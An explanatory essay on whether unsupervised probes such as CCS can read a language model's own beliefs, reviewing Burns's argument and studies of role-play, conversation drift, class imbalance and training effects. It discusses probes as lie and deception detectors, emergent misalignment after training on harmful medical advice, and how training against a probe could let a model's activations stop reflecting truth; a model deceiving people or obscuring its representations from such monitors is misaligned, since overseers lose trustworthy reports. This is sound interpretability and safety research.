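In December 2022, Collin Burns imagined a much larger successor to GPT-3 that learns to predict news articles from their dates. If it came to predict future articles well, it would know more about the world than people do, and people couldn't label its claims reliably. An unsupervised method works the same way whether or not people can answer the question. Burns therefore thought that its success on questions people can answer would be some evidence about how it does on those they can't.

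Burns worried that CCS might not be reliable enough yet. He also worried that the model might have knowledge that isn't connected to sentences, just as the game-playing system MuZero has superhuman concepts but no words for them. Finally, the model would presumably still represent what a person would say, so a probe might find that instead of the model's own belief. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only what a person would say. If so, experiments on them couldn't show which of the two a method would find in a model that represents both.

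Burns answered the second worry with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt contains many extremely hard questions, each followed by the correct answer. A good predictor should continue with correct answers if it knows them. To do that, it has to represent whether a statement is true, because truth is what the earlier answers have in common. Burns put the probability at 75–80% that a superhuman model would represent truth in this way, or that developers could easily get it to. One commenter also thought the odds were better than even, but considered it a harder question whether the representation would be simple enough, since reading off the truth has to be simpler than computing whatever answer minimizes the training loss.

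For the third worry, Burns proposed four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It might represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but not whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt brings him up.
2. A method like CCS can list all of these features, for example by finding one and then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it.
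3. One of them is whether the statement is actually true.
4. Further unsupervised tests can identify that one.

Burns expected the last step to take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

One such test uses questions that only the model can answer. On these, the feature for human opinion should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident. Burns also considered a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system has to keep track of its lies, so he suggested that they should be easier to predict from its representations than from an honest system's.

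### The argument that there are many simulated believers

Farquhar and colleagues doubted the first hypothesis. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth.

The DeepMind group expected stronger models to simulate other AI systems too, including near-copies of themselves. When a model examines a claim, it helps to work out what would follow if the model were wrong about it. This amounts to simulating a reasoner that differs from the model only on that claim. Such a reasoner would also answer superhuman questions confidently, so Burns's test for human opinion wouldn't exclude it.

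Checking answers would often fail to expose a near-copy either. If the near-copy disagrees with the truth on one question in a thousand, the chance that 600 randomly chosen questions include no disagreement is $0.999^{600}$, or about 55%. If it disagrees only on questions people can't check, checking more answers won't expose it.

Burns and the DeepMind group are partly counting different things. Burns counted the features a model represents on an ordinary question, while the DeepMind group counted all the believers a model could represent if a prompt called for them. A model might be able to simulate a million believers and still represent only two views of any one question. Choosing between those two would take one bit of information, instead of the roughly twenty needed to choose among a million. But the prompt would then help determine which two views are present, and the model's own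 view might not be one of them.

The group also questioned whether a model's own beliefs would be consistent, because even approximately following the laws of probability across many connected claims takes an enormous amount of computation. A commenter went further and argued that a model trained only to predict human text has no beliefs of its own. The closest thing would be an average of human opinion, and only later training towards a single assistant character might create something more.

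In 2023, five members of the group were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly in carrying out alignment strategies, and 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency methods in general. Most were also 90–95% confident, and one was 75% confident, that CCS can find the beliefs of simulated characters, although their own experiment had failed to show it. They had tried to build a deception detector with CCS, and they based these estimates on arguments as much as on data.

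The group named three findings that would substantially change their minds:

- a demonstration, from the workings of the model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge;
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found.

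They found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently. A method would then have to search for that difference.

Even if Burns is right about the number of features, a probe on a stronger model deserves trust only if five conditions hold.

### The model represents truths that people cannot check

Researchers can score a probe only on questions whose answers they know, so they test this condition with questions that are hard but not impossible. Mallen and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset, measuring the difficulty of addition problems, for example, by the size of the smaller number. Their models answered wrongly when the prompt named Bob, but a probe trained with correct labels recovered the right answers to Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

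The models therefore represented answers they had learned not to give. Transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones also improved as the models became more capable. But the models had learned these tasks from correct labels, so the result doesn't show that a model will represent truths that nobody could have taught it.

Poulis and colleagues found that truth can be hard to read from a model's activations even when people can easily check the answer. On equations with three arithmetic operations, a probe trained with correct labels reached an AUROC of only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. The activations for true and false equations were largely intermixed. For statements about how many cities in a list belong to a country, probes became less accurate once the list had three cities.

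A stronger model can probably do more of this work before it writes anything, but it will still need to write out intermediate steps to answer some questions. For those questions, a probe applied when the model has read only the question may find no answer. Probing the activations after the model has finished reasoning might help, but Poulis and colleagues didn't test reasoning models. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, and their newest was from 2024. The largest model Mallen and colleagues tested, Pythia-12B, is from 2023.

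Forecasts would provide a better test. Nobody knows the answers when the probe makes its predictions, but the answers eventually arrive.

### Its own belief is more salient than any simulated belief

Mallen and colleagues also tested whether a probe follows the truth or the character in the prompt. They trained probes on questions with Alice's name and tested them on questions with Bob's name that the two would answer differently. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answers. The best probe trained with labels recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead.

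CCS and the top principal component rarely switched to Bob's answers after training on Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues considered this tendency to give context-independent answers the most useful property of both methods. But Bob's errors followed shallow rules. In one task, he judged whether two sentences conflict by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The truth should be easier to separate from a rule like that than from the beliefs of a well-informed person.

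Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested more realistic believers in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. They then used labeled probes to score false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

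After training on 300 questions answered in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But the truth scores of false claims the character would have accepted rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted in the character's time and are still true. When a user challenged the false claims, the model defended them only 14% of the time. The direction separating claims the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

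This is some evidence for the difference that the DeepMind group asked about, because the model kept what is true apart from what its character believed. It doesn't explain how the model does so or establish which of the two is more salient, since Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes with labels and didn't compare the variance along the two directions. An unsupervised method would have to pick out one of them, and on Chinchilla-70B such methods found Alice's stated opinion instead of the truth. These two 70-billion-parameter models are the largest tested for this condition. The newest is Qwen3 8B, from 2025, on which Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their main experiments.

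### The order holds across prompts and conversations

Even if a model's own belief is the most salient feature in one setting, changing the wording can alter the result. Mallen and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B by replacing their single question format with a random mixture of at least ten. The table shows the share of the gap each method recovered when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In the last column, every question in the mixture ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

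| Method | One format | Mixed formats | Mixed formats with a standard ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| Top component | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| Labeled probe on contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |

The labeled probe worked well with mixed formats, so the model still represented the answers. The unsupervised methods almost completely failed to find them, presumably because the differences in format produced other variation. Asking the same question at the end mostly fixed this. Researchers can control the format of a test set, but not the many formats of text in ordinary use.

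Irrelevant context can also move a probe's score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* measured this with pairs of related sentences. Let $p(h)$ be a probe's score for a statement on its own, $p(h; q)$ its score after a relevant premise, and $p(h; q')$ its score after an unrelated one. The error is

$$E = \frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q) - p(h)|}.$$

The error should be close to 0, and a value of 1 means the unrelated premise moved the score as far as the relevant one. On school science questions with Llama-2-7B, the average error was between 0.79 and 1.22 for probes trained without premises. Training on examples with premises lowered it to between 0.56 and 0.67. The errors weren't consistently lower in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made probes more likely to treat an earlier assertion as true even when it conflicted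 with the model's own assessment.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. They trained labeled probes on simple yes-no questions and then replayed conversations written in advance. In one, the model appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The probe continued to score factual answers higher than nonfactual ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but it came to score nonfactual answers higher on questions about the topic of the conversation.

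One explanation for the flipped scores is that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give. To guard against this, the training data included an "opposite day" prompt, under which the model should give the reverse of every correct answer. The probe's direction had to work both with and without this prompt, but its scores still flipped during the conversations.

The role the model played in the text mattered more than the text's content. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the scores partway back.

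Lampinen and colleagues also trained CCS 100 times on the simple questions and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on new ones. In the longer conversations, these probes showed similar reversals on questions about the topic. They often did worse than chance on general questions, where the labeled probes still did well.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that playing a character hardly changed the truth representation. Lampinen and colleagues scored answers that the model appeared to give. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements from the user, but they got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. Lampinen and colleagues' conversations may have had a stronger effect because the model appeared to have already defended the claims at length. The topics also differed, and whether a language model is conscious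 is less settled than whether the aether exists. But the chakra questions had clearer answers, and the model's own accuracy on them still fell from 78% to 0%.

A reversal doesn't prove that the model had lost track of the truth, because another direction might have continued to represent it, as in Mallen and colleagues' models. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't train CCS inside the conversations, so they tested whether a direction keeps its meaning, not whether truth remains the most salient feature. Still, a direction that changes its meaning is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model with a fixed probe.

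Larger models don't seem to do better. The changes were large in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and barely present at 4 billion, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of context. Chinchilla-70B is the largest model on which researchers have compared wordings, and Gemma 3 27B is the largest on which they have studied whole conversations. Qwen3 14B is the newest, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with, so Lampinen and colleagues could test it only on opposite day.

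### The order on checkable questions carries over to the rest

Extending the earlier simplified picture of a contrast pair shows why this condition is the hardest to verify, although the extension is an illustration, not a published result. The difference between the two halves is still $2s\,t + 2a\,r$, where $s$ is the true answer, but $a$ is now what people believe instead of Alice's opinion. Let the directions $t$ and $r$ be perpendicular, and suppose people are always right on checkable questions, so $a = s$. The difference on those questions is then $2s(t + r)$. The two directions appear only as a sum, so a probe trained on these questions will point along $t + r$.

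On a new question, the reading along that sum is

$$2s\,|t|^2 + 2a\,|r|^2.$$

If human belief has three times the scale of truth, the probe's reading is $2s + 18a$, where $s$ is the true answer and $a$ is the human answer. The probe then gives the human answer when people are confidently wrong. If truth has three times the scale of human belief, the reading is $18s + 2a$, and the probe gives the true answer in those cases. On every checkable question, the two answers agree and both probes read $20s$, so no test on those questions can show which scale is larger.

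The picture also supports part of Burns's argument. Where people have no opinion, $a$ is 0, and both probes give the true answer. A researcher could also train a new probe on the uncheckable questions. If people have opinions on only a share $u$ of these questions, and those opinions are unrelated to the truth, the variance of human belief shrinks in proportion to $u$. If human belief has three times the scale of truth, it would have less variance than truth once $u$ falls below one-ninth. Burns's hope is therefore most reasonable where people are ignorant and less reasonable where they are mistaken. It doesn't help against a simulated AI system that has confident answers to everything.

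The balance of true and false answers may change too. If someone collects code to search for hidden malicious commands, most of it will be harmless. When 99% of the examples have the same correct answer, normalization leaves truth with only $4 \times 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 4%, of the variance it would have in a balanced set. A minor competing feature could then have more variance than truth. Canavan and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 with training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. No method performed reliably well on the unbalanced sets or on the study's other challenges. Nobody would know how unbalanced a set is if people can't check the answers.

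Transfer from easy to hard questions gives the best available evidence, and it varies greatly by task. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, CCS probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 93% of the gap on Bob's hard questions about the sentiment of reviews, but only 28% on his hard science questions. For CCS and the top component, accuracy on easy questions predicted accuracy on hard ones well, and better than it did for labeled probes. That would be useful because people can check the easy questions. But the experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters and hard questions that people could also answer. Poulis and colleagues found that even labeled probes trained on two-step arithmetic had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step problems.

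Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, is the largest model in these tests and one of the newest. None of the tests included a question on which the model was right and informed people were confidently wrong, which is where the two probes in the example would disagree.

### Training has not weakened the signal

Burns assumed that the model wouldn't actively obscure its representations. Training that changes only a model's answers can leave its representations largely intact. Mallen and colleagues usually trained their models by adjusting a small set of added weights. When they adjusted all the weights instead, their probes still recovered an average of 53% of the gap, compared with 56%.

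Other kinds of training have larger effects. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B more intensively, first on a written description of a character and then on the character's reflections about itself. The model then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. Its new truth direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original one, compared with 0.82 after ordinary training on the character's answers. The model's scores for modern facts that the character's era would have rejected also fell.

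Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmful medical advice. False statements that denied or excused historical atrocities then moved 0.28 towards the true end of the paper's scale. The similarity between the truth directions before and after training was about 0.58.

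After such training, an old probe may no longer point in the right direction. Sturgeon and colleagues could fit new probes because they had labels. An unsupervised search on the changed model might find the model's new view of the world, which could be less accurate than the old one.

None of these experiments trained a model against a probe. If developers use a probe's score as a training target, they reward any change that improves the score. The model may become more truthful, or its activations may change so that the probe no longer measures truth, and developers can't tell which happened from the score alone. Keeping the probe out of training removes this direct pressure, but other training can still move the direction by accident. Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, is the largest model in these experiments and Qwen3 8B the newest, so the results are little guide to how the much longer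 training of current models has affected the signal.
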